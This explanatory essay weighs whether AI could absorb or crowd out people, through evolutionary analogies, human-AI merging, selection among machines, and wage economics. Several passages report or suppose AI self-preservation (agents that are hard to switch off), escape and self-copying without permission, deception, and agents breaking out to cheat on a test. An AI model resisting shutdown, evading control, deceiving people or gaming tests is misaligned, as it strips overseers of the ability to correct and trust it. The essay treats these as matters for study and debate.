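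Companies also update AI centrally, so when one changes its model, millions of families' assistants change with it. This removes many of the differences that selection would need, as if the experimenters had mixed all 60 wells together and refilled the plate from the mixture. Parents could still pass on saved conversations and settings, and perhaps a habit of letting the assistant decide. But children also pick up habits from friends, teachers and strangers, and selection has little effect without lines of descent. Nejad Kourki reports that the philosopher Kim Sterelny makes a similar argument about culture in general, where people learn from so many sources that a trait often has no clear parent.

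Businesses might avoid most of these difficulties. They vary and compete, but ordinarily they don't reproduce in the evolutionary sense. Rainey suggests in a 2026 paper that AI could change this by making a firm's routines and knowledge portable. For example, a dental clinic might have an AI system that handles bookings, trains staff and advises on when a tooth needs a crown. The owner could copy the system to another town, where it would recruit new people and run a similar clinic. Profitable clinics would be copied more often. There would be plenty of rivals, and a new clinic could open within months and would resemble its parent. Rainey expects firms like this would tend to hire, train and keep people who comply with the AI's routines.

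This is the most convincing of his examples, partly because it doesn't require a law to last for centuries or anyone's children to inherit anything. It also changes people less than a true transition would. A dentist at the clinic goes home in the evening, sits on the school board and can resign, and her daughter may become a plumber. Selection would act on the clinics, changing who works in them and how, but not human biology. The dentist could still be absorbed at work, especially if every clinic within driving distance ran on a similar system. If they all rented it from one supplier, central updates would again remove most of the variation, and the supplier would determine how the clinics changed, rather than evolution.

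### What the mitochondrion lost

Rainey and Hochberg draw most on a comparison with the complex cell. According to Rainey's 2026 paper, one of the two microbes that formed it, an archaeon, gave rise to the nucleus, which holds most of the cell's information and regulates its activity. The other, a bacterium, became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy.

Mitochondria lost most of their genes, and with them the ability to live outside the cell. Human mitochondria have 37 genes left, while free-living bacteria commonly have thousands. But mitochondria still function in the cells of nearly all animals and plants, so by numbers alone they have been extremely successful.

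Rainey thinks people could end up in the same position, essential but subordinate. Having invented AI would not protect them, because selection would act on the combined whole regardless of where its parts came from. The part best placed to coordinate the whole could end up controlling it.

The comparison with mitochondria shows that a part can be indispensable and still have no say. It is a poorer guide to how people might become parts. Mitochondria lost genes over an immense number of generations, inside cells that lived or died as units, and people are not sealed into anything comparable. People can lose skills much faster, within a working life, but they can also relearn them. They can also argue about AI and pass laws, whereas the bacterium that became the mitochondrion could not foresee its fate. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology accordingly expects the outcome to depend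 more on governance than on technology.

A part that is essential now may not stay essential, even if it is a mitochondrion. In 2016 a team led by the biologist Anna Karnkowska reported that *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism from the gut of a chinchilla, has no mitochondria at all, though its ancestors had them. It gets its energy in another way and does the mitochondrion's other vital job with machinery its ancestors acquired from bacteria.

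### Merging on purpose

Some people would rather join the machines deliberately than drift into dependence on them. Elon Musk, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, has long argued that people will fall behind AI unless they can exchange information with computers much faster than they can type or talk. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a related case in his 2017 essay *The Merge*. He reasoned that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so it would be better for people and AI to be on one team. He thought the merger had already started, because people take instructions from their phones about what to do and when.

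*Instrumental succession* also presents the merger as under way, on the grounds that large language models are built from human thought and reflect human values. It warns that a small number of powerful people and organisations are setting the terms, often without much deliberation. The warning is stronger than the argument. Rainey's point about origins applies here too, because what something came from does not settle who controls it, just as writers have no vote on how a library that holds their books is run.

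The word "merging" tells us very little if it covers owning a phone, since nearly everyone would then have merged. Shi (2026) offers a more useful five-level scale in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*. At the lowest level, the AI is a tool that people can put down without changing how they think. At the highest, a person and an AI jointly maintain memories of the same events. If the person remembered a meeting differently, the AI's record would change, and the record would in turn alter what the person later recalled or concluded. The person's own goals would still guide the process.

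Shi finds that AI commonly organises information for people today, but that the top level of the scale is "not established". Heavy use does not amount to merging. A driver may be lost without satellite navigation, but she still consults it as something outside her mind. The scale also measures something different from the biologists' test, because a person and an AI could think as one without ever having offspring, and a new evolutionary individual might have no mind of its own.

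Brain implants are a long way from the top level. In 2026 they are mainly experimental medical devices for people with severe disabilities. Neuralink's implant reads signals through about a thousand electrodes in a part of the brain that controls movement, so that a paralysed person can move a cursor by intending to move. The company said in January 2026 that 21 people had joined its trials. In the same month Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, announced about $250 million in funding from investors including OpenAI. It hopes to connect with the brain through molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes, but the work is still at the research stage.

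Implants can greatly help the people who receive them. In 2024 researchers at the University of California, Davis, described a man whose speech had become almost impossible to understand because of a disease of the motor nerves. An implant turned his attempts at speech into text with about 97% accuracy, and he could hold conversations at around 32 words a minute. That is much slower than ordinary speech. The implant also carries information only out of the brain, and no implant can put something like the contents of a contract into it.

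### Ten bits a second

Even a perfect implant might not speed people up much. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. A fast typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or about ten letters a second, and English is so predictable that each letter conveys only around one bit. They found similar rates in video games and card-memorising competitions. The senses, by contrast, take in roughly a billion bits a second.

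Zheng and Meister conclude that the slow stage is in the brain, not the fingers. If so, Musk's implant would speed up a stage that isn't causing the delay. They suggest that a telephone would serve him just as well.

Their estimate covers deliberate behaviour and may miss much of what the brain does. Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected in 2025 that the brain must handle far more than 10 bits a second to control a moving body. People can also be useful at a low rate. A company director who says "no" to closing a factory conveys about one bit, and that may be enough to keep it open. People could still matter in a merged system if it left the important decisions to them and waited for their answers.

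Competition might make it unprofitable to wait for human decisions. Imagine two firms that trade electricity, one run entirely by machines and the other with a human trader who approves each deal through an implant. If her judgement improves the deals enough, her firm gains by waiting for her. Otherwise it loses business to its faster rival, and her employers will be tempted to let her approve deals in batches, and eventually to send her only a summary at the end of the day. Even with a better connection, she would keep her job only if her judgement was worth the delay. Moravec expected this sort of competition to push people out.

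### What people add to a team

Experiments on people working with AI give some idea of how much that judgement adds. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled the results of 106 such experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

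How well people and AI did together depended a lot on which was better alone. In one experiment on identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. People who were better than the AI at the task seem to have known when to overrule it, while those who were worse overruled it when they shouldn't have. Combining people and AI worked less well for making decisions than for creating things such as text and images.

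Those experiments were published by the middle of 2023, and many used much weaker or narrower AI than people have today. But later trials in medicine showed the same problem. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult written cases. Doctors who could consult the language model GPT-4 scored 76%, against 74% for those who used only their ordinary resources. GPT-4 by itself scored 92%, so many of the doctors got little out of a model that did better than they did.

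Members of the public did no better in a 2026 trial of nearly 1,300 people by Andrew Bean and colleagues. The chatbots identified a relevant condition in about 95% of the written cases when given the full text. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 35%, no improvement on people who used a search engine or any other method they chose. Some chatbot users left out details that the chatbot needed. This was a failure of communication more than of judgement, so better design might fix some of it.

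Results in business have been more encouraging. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) asked 776 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas. One person with AI did about as well as two people without it, and pairs with AI were the most likely to produce the best ideas. But the experiment didn't test AI alone, so it cannot show how much the people contributed.

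Stronger models have since overtaken the AI in all three trials. The pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found suggests that this makes the human's role harder to justify on performance alone. This shift has already happened in chess. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, beating grandmasters who had their own computers. Chess programs have since become so strong that a person's advice seldom improves their play. Huge numbers of people still play chess, mostly against one another, under rules that forbid consulting a computer.

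## Would selection among machines crowd people out?

AI systems increasingly compete with people, and with one another, for customers, money and computing power, because few activities exclude machines as human chess does. If the systems that spread furthest were those that acted in their own interest, they might displace people without anyone having planned it, as grey squirrels have displaced red ones.

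In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must differ in their traits, those differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents in those traits. The conditions don't require genes or even living things, so machines could meet them.

AI systems differ because rival companies build them and customers adapt them to jobs ranging from answering complaints to guiding missiles. They also spread at different rates, since people copy or rent the useful ones and abandon the rest. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) compares this to the history of web browsers in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Internet Explorer lost its users to better browsers even though Microsoft had prevented people from removing it, and Microsoft now builds its own browser on the technology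 behind Google Chrome.

It is less obvious that AI systems have anything like parents and offspring. Hendrycks replies that each version only has to resemble earlier ones, which is a looser standard than Rainey's requirement of offspring. A company can copy a model exactly, modify it, or reuse its training data for the next one. Agents can also imitate other agents, as some in OpenAI's tests apparently did when they adopted their predecessors' way of signing messages.

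By the looser standard, AI systems probably already meet all three conditions. Breakfast cereals meet them too, since they differ, sell at different rates and mostly resemble last year's. We can infer from the conditions that some kinds will become common, but not which kinds.

### From competition to selfish machines

Hendrycks's argument starts with competition between companies and between armies. A company that lets an AI system write its advertisements saves money. At first the staff check everything, but after a year without a serious mistake the checks look wasteful, and the company drops them. It then stops writing detailed instructions and just asks for a new campaign. Later it gives the system a bank account and the power to hire people. Rivals have to do the same or lose business, even if they would rather not.

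The companies give their agents different limits. One tells its agent never to break the law, while another, less scrupulous company tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The agent with the looser instruction has more options, so Hendrycks expects it generally to do better. Other companies copy what works, and over many rounds of copying, agents with weak limits become common.

Self-preservation could spread in the same way. Suppose a hospital has one agent that staff can switch off in a minute, and another that is harder to remove because it runs the rotas, the pharmacy and the lifts. When the hospital needs to save money, it switches off the first. The second agent may not want to survive, and its designers may never have thought about the matter, but it is still running the next year, and the supplier has learned that customers keep products like it.

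Hendrycks calls such systems *selfish*, meaning that their behaviour helps them spread, often at others' expense. He compares them to the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat the ant and become infected. The fluke doesn't need to intend any of this. Natural selection also produces cooperation, mainly between relatives and between animals that can return favours. Hendrycks doubts that cooperation would protect people, because machines that surpassed them would eventually need little help from them.

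In the last step, AI systems take over the design of new AI systems, and human intentions have less influence with each generation. This could happen quickly, because a program can copy itself and edit the copy as fast as the hardware allows, whereas raising and educating a person takes about 20 years. Hendrycks presents the whole sequence as speculative and accepts that international and economic coordination on an unprecedented scale could prevent it.

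Weak limits may not lead to commercial success. Agents that break the law sometimes get caught, and their owners then pay fines or lose customers. Hendrycks answers that a clever agent would break the law only when the likely profit exceeded the likely fine. Buyers might still avoid such an agent, since one that lies to a shopkeeper's suppliers might also lie to the shopkeeper.

His historical evidence shows that developers have been willing to give up understanding for performance. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. The systems that replaced such programs learn for themselves, and their makers can't fully explain what they do. This doesn't show that developers would also choose selfish machines, because a system can be hard to understand and still do what its owner wants.

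### How fast a trait can spread

Suppose that one agent in 100 has a trait that helps it spread, such as being hard to switch off, and that in each generation these agents leave 10% more copies than the others. The ratio of agents with the trait to agents without it starts at 1 to 99 and is multiplied by 1.1 each generation, so after *n* generations it is 1.1ⁿ ÷ 99. Agents with the trait become the majority when this ratio passes 1, which takes 49 generations.

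Most of the change comes late. The trait's share rises only from 1% to about 1.1% in the first generation, and it is still about 9% after 24 generations. Anyone who checked then might reasonably conclude that the trait would probably stay uncommon.

Forty-nine generations would take about 12 years at a company that replaced its models four times a year, and seven weeks among agents that copied themselves daily. If the advantage were 1% instead of 10%, the trait would take 462 generations to reach a majority.

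People can also select against agents that are awkward to switch off, and the trait will spread only if its advantage outweighs their efforts. If they found and deleted one in eleven of the agents with the trait in each generation, they would exactly cancel the 10% advantage, and if they deleted more, the trait would become rarer.

### Why growing faster is not enough

The same arithmetic would work for a trait that made agents more polite. It shows how one kind of machine replaces another, but it doesn't include people. Ecologists use the *Lotka–Volterra competition model* for two populations that need some of the same resources. The example below uses invented numbers to illustrate the model and is not a forecast.

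Suppose that a region's land, water and energy could support 10 villages if there were no data centres, or 100 data centres if there were no villages. Call the number of villages *H* and the number of data centres *M*. The model then gives

growth in villages = *r* × *H* × (1 − (*H* + *aM*) ÷ 10)

Here *r* is how fast villages multiply when there is plenty of room, and *a* is the share of one village's needs that each data centre takes. The data centres have a matching equation, with their own growth rate and a limit of 100.

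Suppose that the data centres have reached their limit and very few villages are left. With *M* at 100 and *H* close to zero, the bracket is about 1 − 10*a*. The villages can recover only if this is above zero, so people persist only if *a* is below 0.1, meaning that each data centre takes less than a tenth of what a village needs.

The growth rate *r* does not affect that result, because it multiplies the bracket and cannot change its sign. Villages would persist if *a* were 0.05, even if they multiplied a thousand times more slowly than data centres, but would die out if *a* were 0.2 and the data centres were already established, even if the villages multiplied faster. Growth rates do affect how long people have to notice the problem and respond.

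Even if the villages persist, there may be few of them. If *a* is 0.05, and each village uses as much of what the machines need as a data centre does, the model settles at about 5 villages and 95 data centres. If *a* is 0.09, only about one village remains. The villages' head start saves them only if they use it to keep the data centres from getting established. On these numbers, that would require each village to deny the machines enough resources for more than ten data centres, perhaps through planning laws.

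A single number for *a* also doesn't show that people need several things at once. A village with plenty of electricity still fails if it has no water. The model leaves out trade and ownership too. Machines can also add to what people have, for example by improving irrigation. If they add more than they take, *a* is negative, and adding data centres increases the number of villages.

### Breeders and ecosystems

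In an April 2026 paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned that *evolvable AI*, meaning AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution, may soon appear. Their abstract, which The Living Library reproduces, distinguishes two settings. In a *breeder* setting, people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce. In an *ecosystem* setting, success depends on an open environment, and human control erodes.

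Tierra, which Tom Ray designed more than 30 years ago, was a small digital ecosystem of this kind. Its programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and nobody gave them any other goal. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* recounts that parasites evolved that skipped the resource-intensive steps of copying and took what they needed from their neighbours. The hosts then evolved resistance, and parasites of the parasites appeared. So very simple programs can evolve to exploit others without anyone intending it. But Tierra was a closed system in which programs only had to copy themselves to succeed, whereas a commercial AI system also has to satisfy somebody.

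Breeder settings are much more common in AI research. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, keeps an archive of agents that write code. It picks one, uses a language model to make a modified version, and tests the result on programming problems. The April paper treats such methods as a move towards the ecosystem setting. The philosopher Maarten Boudry disagrees in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* because people chose the programming problems and so decide which agents have descendants. He seems right about this system, since its agents can rewrite themselves in unforeseen ways but cannot change what they are rewarded for.

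Müller, Steels and Szathmáry do not think breeding is safe either. Farmers have bred cows for milk and maize for bigger cobs, which doesn't help the cow or the maize escape, but AI developers select for intelligence, which might help an AI escape. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, thousands of years of breeding have made farm animals easier to control, but breeding more intelligent machines could make them better at deceiving people and escaping.

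The three researchers also warn that imperfect control selects for AI systems that can evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose that inspectors delete half of all unauthorised agents in every generation, but one agent in 10,000 belongs to a strain that they cannot detect. If the two strains are otherwise alike, the hidden one doubles relative to the other each generation and makes up more than half of the population after 14 generations. Deleting a larger share of the detectable agents would speed this up. The researchers therefore want human control over the reproduction of AI systems to be "absolute and complete".

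That may be more than is necessary. Vaccination eradicated smallpox without reaching everyone. Imperfect control can succeed if it eliminates a population before a resistant strain appears, which is much more likely with 50 escaped agents than with 50 million.

Machines could endanger people without being cleverer than them. The HUN-REN Centre gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without any intelligence. It also reports the researchers' view that, because people and AI systems share resources, an efficient self-replicating system would "sooner or later" divert some that people need to survive. The researchers present this as a general rule, but in the competition model it depends on how much each machine takes and whether anything limits their number.

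### Are the machines domesticated?

Boudry had already criticised Hendrycks before the April paper appeared. In *The Selfish Machine?*, he and a fellow philosopher, Simon Friederich, argued that AI systems are domesticated and that domestication can produce the opposite of selfishness. They accepted that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, but dogs meet them too. People have selected many breeds for obedience and gentleness, and have often killed dogs that attacked them or stopped those dogs from breeding.

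Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. He uses a broad definition, which covers dog breeding, to show that AI systems evolve. He then predicts that they will be selfish, but selfishness is typical of *blind* selection, where no intelligent being does the choosing. In their view, what matters is who controls reproduction. OpenAI decided to build GPT-5, and people decided whether to release it. GPT-4 did not produce it by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

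This is a strong objection to Hendrycks's claim that competition alone would produce selfish machines, but it is less reassuring about the machines themselves, as Boudry and Friederich partly acknowledge. They point out that an army could breed AI systems to kill, and these would still count as domesticated. They also mention that most house cats choose their own mates, which makes cats only partly domesticated by this standard. Biologists do not agree on the standard. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) argue in *A universally applicable definition for domestication* that domestic species arose through a wider range of relationships than human control, and that no existing definition reliably separates domestic from non-domestic populations.

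Competition between companies doesn't have to make products more dangerous. Boudry and Friederich give the example of aviation, which has become much safer although airlines compete fiercely. Passengers avoid airlines that seem unsafe, and regulators investigate crashes. The security failures behind the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to the bankruptcy of Pan Am. But unsafe planes endanger the airline's own customers, whereas someone who buys an AI agent may profit from its dishonesty while strangers are harmed. Customer pressure alone would therefore probably do less to make agents safe than it did for planes.

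The April paper objected that nobody is in charge of the breeding. Many companies publish their models' *weights*, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can copy and alter the model. Even if its maker selected for docility, a social media platform might select versions that keep people scrolling, and criminals might select versions that get past filters. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that for most of the history of farming, thousands of people likewise bred animals and crops with different aims and no central plan. He compares an addictive AI system to a cigarette, which harms people because a company designed it for profit.

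Boudry is right that this is still breeding, but having many breeders makes it harder to stop the copying once it has gone wrong. A single company that controls a model can withdraw it, but if 10,000 people have the weights on their own computers, they would all have to agree to delete them.

Boudry also points out that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves. The agents in OpenAI's tests could write code and use networks, and they broke out to cheat on a test. There is no sign, however, that they had been selected over generations for their ability to escape. So the incident supports the worry that capable systems are harder to contain, but gives little support to the evolutionary explanation for why they would try to escape.

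### The exchange in July

*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a short version of Boudry's objection, followed by a response. In the response, *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeders will increasingly have to judge AI systems by their behaviour, because the systems are becoming too complex to judge any other way. A test of behaviour can easily miss a rare but catastrophic failure. If a system did something disastrous once in a million tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks would miss it about 99% of the time.

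Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that dog breeders also judged by behaviour for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. That is true, but a breeder's mistake usually affects one dog, while a developer who misjudges a model may release millions of copies with the same fault.

They also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues say deception, whether it evolved or came from training, gives an AI system leverage over people. The system could use that leverage to gain new abilities, including the ability to reproduce. Boudry thinks today's language models only appear to deceive. In biology, a deceiver gains something for itself or its genes, as a moth does when false eyes on its wings frighten off a bird. He argues that a language model has nothing to gain from fooling anyone because its future does not depend on it.

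This seems too strong. Hendrycks points out that developers who reward a model for answers that look right may reinforce false answers that convinced them. Those answers then shape the model, even if it has no interests of its own. Boudry could fairly reply that developers also try to find and train away such behaviour, and that selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers stopping it.

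The April paper said that no known agent could fully replicate itself, according to The Brighter Side of News, whereas the July reply cites reports of AI systems copying themselves without explicit prompting or permission. Müller and colleagues claim only that this copying makes uncontrolled evolution possible, not that it resulted from evolution. A copy would still need a computer to run on, and whoever pays for that computer may notice the copy.

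Both sides want to prevent the release of self-replicating agents. Boudry supports a ban, although he expects some agents to get loose eventually, by accident or because somebody wants them to. He doubts this would end the world, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and antivirus companies have kept up with computer viruses for decades. He expects obedient AI systems to hunt down the feral ones.

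The comparison with parasites is reassuring only as long as the machines depend on people. A parasite that kills all its hosts dies with them, but a grey squirrel does not need red squirrels. The record of computer viruses is also less relevant than it seems, because most of them copy themselves without changing. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge this, though Boudry adds that some viruses rewrite their own code.

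Müller and colleagues argue that when experts disagree and society could collapse, governments should plan for the worst case. Boudry objects that excessive caution also does harm. He says it slowed the spread of nuclear power, which led to thousands of deaths from air pollution. His objection applies most strongly to restrictions on useful AI in general. But banning agents that copy themselves without permission would sacrifice very little, since hardly anyone needs a travel-booking agent or an accounting program that can do this.

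### When should regulators worry?

A regulator cannot enforce a rule against "ecosystem settings" without some way of recognising one. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose assessing five properties of an AI system together with the tools and services around it. An assessor would ask whether it can

- start new copies of itself,
- pass on its memories, tools or code,
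- alter what it passes on,
- do better or worse because of those alterations, through sales or test scores, for example, and
- act on the outside world, for example by renting computers or controlling robots.

A plumbing firm's booking agent might have four of the five. It remembers customers, rewrites its own instructions, competes with other agents and uses the web. If only the firm can install another copy, the firm is still the breeder. An update that let the agent rent a server and install itself there would change this, even if its answers to customers stayed the same. A test of the model's abilities alone could therefore miss the change.

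Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact systems to record which earlier versions each version came from. They propose that no system should acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. They also want developers to be able to revoke any version and to test in advance whether it shuts down when told to.

They call for measurable thresholds but mostly list prohibitions without numbers. One measure that might serve comes from epidemiology, the average number of people each infected person infects. For AI systems, the equivalent would be the average number of further unauthorised copies each unauthorised copy produces before someone deletes it. An outbreak dies out if this average stays below one and can grow if it stays above one. A regulator could estimate the average in a sealed test network, though agents might behave differently outside it.

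### Copying and shared resources

Selection among machines could crowd people out against their wishes only if the machines differed in ways that they passed on, people lost control of the copying, and the machines used up things that people need. Selection could also act on combinations of people and AI, such as firms that copy their systems from town to town, but these combinations would still need people.

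Machines already have heritable differences, and the main obstacle to selection among them is people's control over copying. Companies still decide which models to train, and even people who download a model's weights have to choose to copy them and pay for the electricity. The agents in OpenAI's tests recruited other agents and passed on their notes, but OpenAI had launched the agents they recruited. People could lose this control gradually, for instance if companies let agents rent computers and install new agents for convenience.

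Machines and people already compete for electricity, land and water, but less directly than two kinds of squirrel compete for acorns, because machines don't eat and can run in deserts where few people want to live. Machines also still need people to build and repair them, which is the protection Butler relied on. If they no longer did, the outcome would depend on how many machines there were and how much each took from people.

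Obedient machines could also crowd some people out. Boudry and Friederich mention that human beings and their livestock make up more than 96% of the world's mammals by weight. Wild mammals gave way to cattle even though people controlled the cattle's breeding and kept them fenced in. The owners of obedient machines could similarly outbid other people for land and energy, and whether those people could keep up would depend on what they earned.

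## Could people still earn a living once machines did most work better?

Being worse than a machine at every job would not necessarily put anyone out of work. In 1817 the economist David Ricardo explained that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. They gain when each specializes in goods where it has a *comparative advantage*, meaning that it gives up less of other goods to make them than the other party would.

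Suppose a machine can make either 100 loaves or 100 candles an hour, while a person can make either one loaf or two candles. Each candle takes the place of one loaf for the machine but only half a loaf for the person, so she has the comparative advantage in candles. If she makes two candles and swaps them for a loaf and a half, she has more bread than she could have baked in the same hour. The machine's owner gains too, since using the machine to make those candles would have meant baking two fewer loaves.

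Comparative advantage means that a worker and a machine can both gain from trade, but it doesn't guarantee that she can live on her share. If the machine rents for $1 an hour and makes 100 candles in that time, each candle costs a cent, ignoring the wax. If she makes two candles an hour, nobody has to pay her more than 2 cents an hour. She could still eat if bread also costs a cent a loaf. But if someone else would pay her landlord $10 a day for her room, she would need 500 hours' wages to keep it for a day.

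The essay *Malthusian Competition (not as bad as it seems)* argues that, so long as property rights hold, people will keep a comparative advantage in something and will be much richer than they are today. It is right about comparative advantage, but that and secure property don't guarantee a living, since the candle maker has both and still can't pay her rent.

She would earn more if machine time were scarce. If it cost $1,000 an hour, the most anyone would need to pay her would be $20. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin use the example of people trading with ants. Ants are small and weak, but a much more capable being might still trade with them if it had better uses for its time. So people's pay would depend on how much machine time their work saved and what that time was worth.

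### A ceiling on wages

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, applies this reasoning to a whole economy. Pascual Restrepo is an economist at Yale who also sits on an advisory council at the AI company Anthropic. He assumes that the world develops *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which in his model means that computers can do every kind of valuable work, including physical work, given enough computing power (*compute*). He also assumes that the supply of compute is limited at any moment but grows without end.

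Restrepo calls work a *bottleneck* if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, unless its price soars. Producing food and energy are likely examples. Other work is *supplementary*, meaning that the economy can grow while the amount of it stays the same. He suggests literature, hospitality and design, and admits that academic economics may belong there too. In the long run computers take on all the bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. A person's wage then approaches

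wage = *A* × *C*

where *C* is the compute needed to do the same work and *A* is the value of what one more unit of compute could produce. If a bookkeeper's work for a year would take $3,000 of compute, she can earn about $3,000 a year. If she could do several jobs, *C* refers to the one that would take the most compute, because that is where she saves the most.

Some supplementary work may still be done entirely by people. Fortune (2026) reported, as the paper's surprising message, that most jobs will survive because they aren't important enough to replace. This is limited comfort, because people in those jobs earn less than the computing would cost, or someone would automate the work.

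Restrepo argues that comparative advantage need not leave people any of the essential work, because the number of people is limited while compute keeps growing. If only people did the nursing, for example, the economy would have more and more of everything else but the same amount of nursing, and moving some computers into nursing would become worthwhile. Ricardo's principle does not require both sides to specialise. When one side is far larger, it can make both goods and set their relative price, as the machine does with loaves and candles.

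This seems some way off, judging by the estimates Restrepo cites. All the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and a human brain between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸, so the computers would match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, far fewer than the eight billion people alive. Total computing power has grown since those estimates, and nobody knows whether an operation on a chip achieves as much as one in a brain. But the long-run limit he cites is 10⁵⁴ operations a second. At that level, the computing done by human brains would be negligible, and workers' share of all income would fall almost to zero.

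Even a tiny share of a very large economy can be a good income. Restrepo shows that if labour and compute are the only scarce resources, total wages cannot fall below their pre-AGI level. If they did, a group of workers could cut themselves off from AI, work as people used to, and produce more than they had been earning. This guarantee applies only to total wages, so some workers could still lose. It also fails if the group needs land or energy, because it would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo thinks this problem is limited, since AI would help expand the supply of both.

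How people reached that point would also affect them. If a shortage of compute holds automation back, workers move out of each task gradually as computers take it over. But if automation is held back because nobody knows how to automate the work, pay can drop suddenly when someone figures it out. A court interpreter might earn more than ever one year, because she can do something no program can, and lose most of that income the next.

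### Four paths for wages

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model the transition in more detail. They rank tasks by how much compute a machine would need to perform them, and assume that machines gradually take over harder ones. At first this tends to raise wages, because cheap machine work makes the remaining human work more valuable. Later it lowers them, as more people compete for fewer tasks. Investment in new machines pushes wages up as long as those machines still need people for something. Wages therefore depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment, and the paper simulates four scenarios.

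| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They rise roughly in line with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
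| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, with a long tail of harder ones | They collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

With the values that Korinek and Suh chose, a wage collapse in this model is a fall from about 1.4 units of output to 0.5, a drop of nearly two-thirds. In the two AGI scenarios, output eventually grows by 18% a year, doubling about every four years, while wages stay at the lower level.

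This is consistent with Restrepo's guarantee, because he starts from an economy in which people work without any machines. In Korinek and Suh's model, a worker without machines would produce 0.5 units, exactly the level to which wages collapse. Today's wages are higher because many machines are useless without people, and the guarantee does not protect that extra pay.

The results depend a good deal on the assumptions. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, to the business-as-usual scenario and give it a tenth of all income, wages peak after about 10 years. Within 25 years labour is no longer scarce, although machines never take over every task. When AI also speeds up research, wages can rise again even after a collapse. Korinek and Suh think both effects are likely, but their model does not combine them.

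A government could also slow automation. In the baseline AGI scenario, doing so from about year 14 keeps wages growing. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually it loses almost all of the output it could have had.

### Work that people want a person to do

People might keep some jobs because buyers or voters want a human to do them. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. If there are enough of these jobs, labour stays scarce and wages can keep growing, even when machines could do everything.

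The number of such jobs needn't be huge. Suppose wages make up 60% of an economy's income, and output then grows tenfold. If people spent only 6% of the new total on work they wanted a person to do, total wages would buy as much as before. Many workers would have to change jobs, though, and a redundant lorry driver may not be good at the jobs that remain.

Restrepo doubts that a preference for people would survive very good machines. He imagines an AI therapist that knows its patient perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour, and asks who would still insist on a human one. Parents would hardly refuse a sick child a better AI doctor because it lacked a human touch. Korinek and Suh concede that human judges may become hard to justify if AI judges are clearly fairer, and that a robot priest might be impossible to tell from a human one.

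He seems right about medicine, where patients mainly want to get better. But sometimes people value having a human do something. Spectators watch marathons even though a moped is faster than any runner, and a best man's speech would lose something if a machine gave it. No one knows how much of their income people would spend on such things, and the models can't be used to work it out. The buyers would also need an income, which might have to come from owning machines.

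### Are people like horses?

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that people's role in production would shrink, just as the role of horses in farming shrank after the tractor arrived. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, and fewer than 250,000 tractors in 1920. By 1960 they had about three million horses and mules, and more than four million tractors.

Comparative advantage did not keep most farm horses in work. A horse in 1950 must have had a comparative advantage in something, perhaps pulling a cart down a muddy lane, but on most farms its work was worth less than its feed and stabling, so farmers stopped replacing the horses that died.

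Earlier machines had increased demand for horses. Railways carried freight between towns, and horses hauled it from the station to the shop. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee pointed out in 2015 that the number of American horses and mules grew about sixfold between 1840 and 1900, while railways and the telegraph were spreading. Korinek and Suh's model produces a similar pattern for wages. So the fact that past machines raised people's wages is weak evidence that wages would rise once machines could do the rest of the work too.

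Unlike horses, however, people can learn new trades, and they don't depend on an owner who decides whether to breed them. They also buy things, vote and own property.

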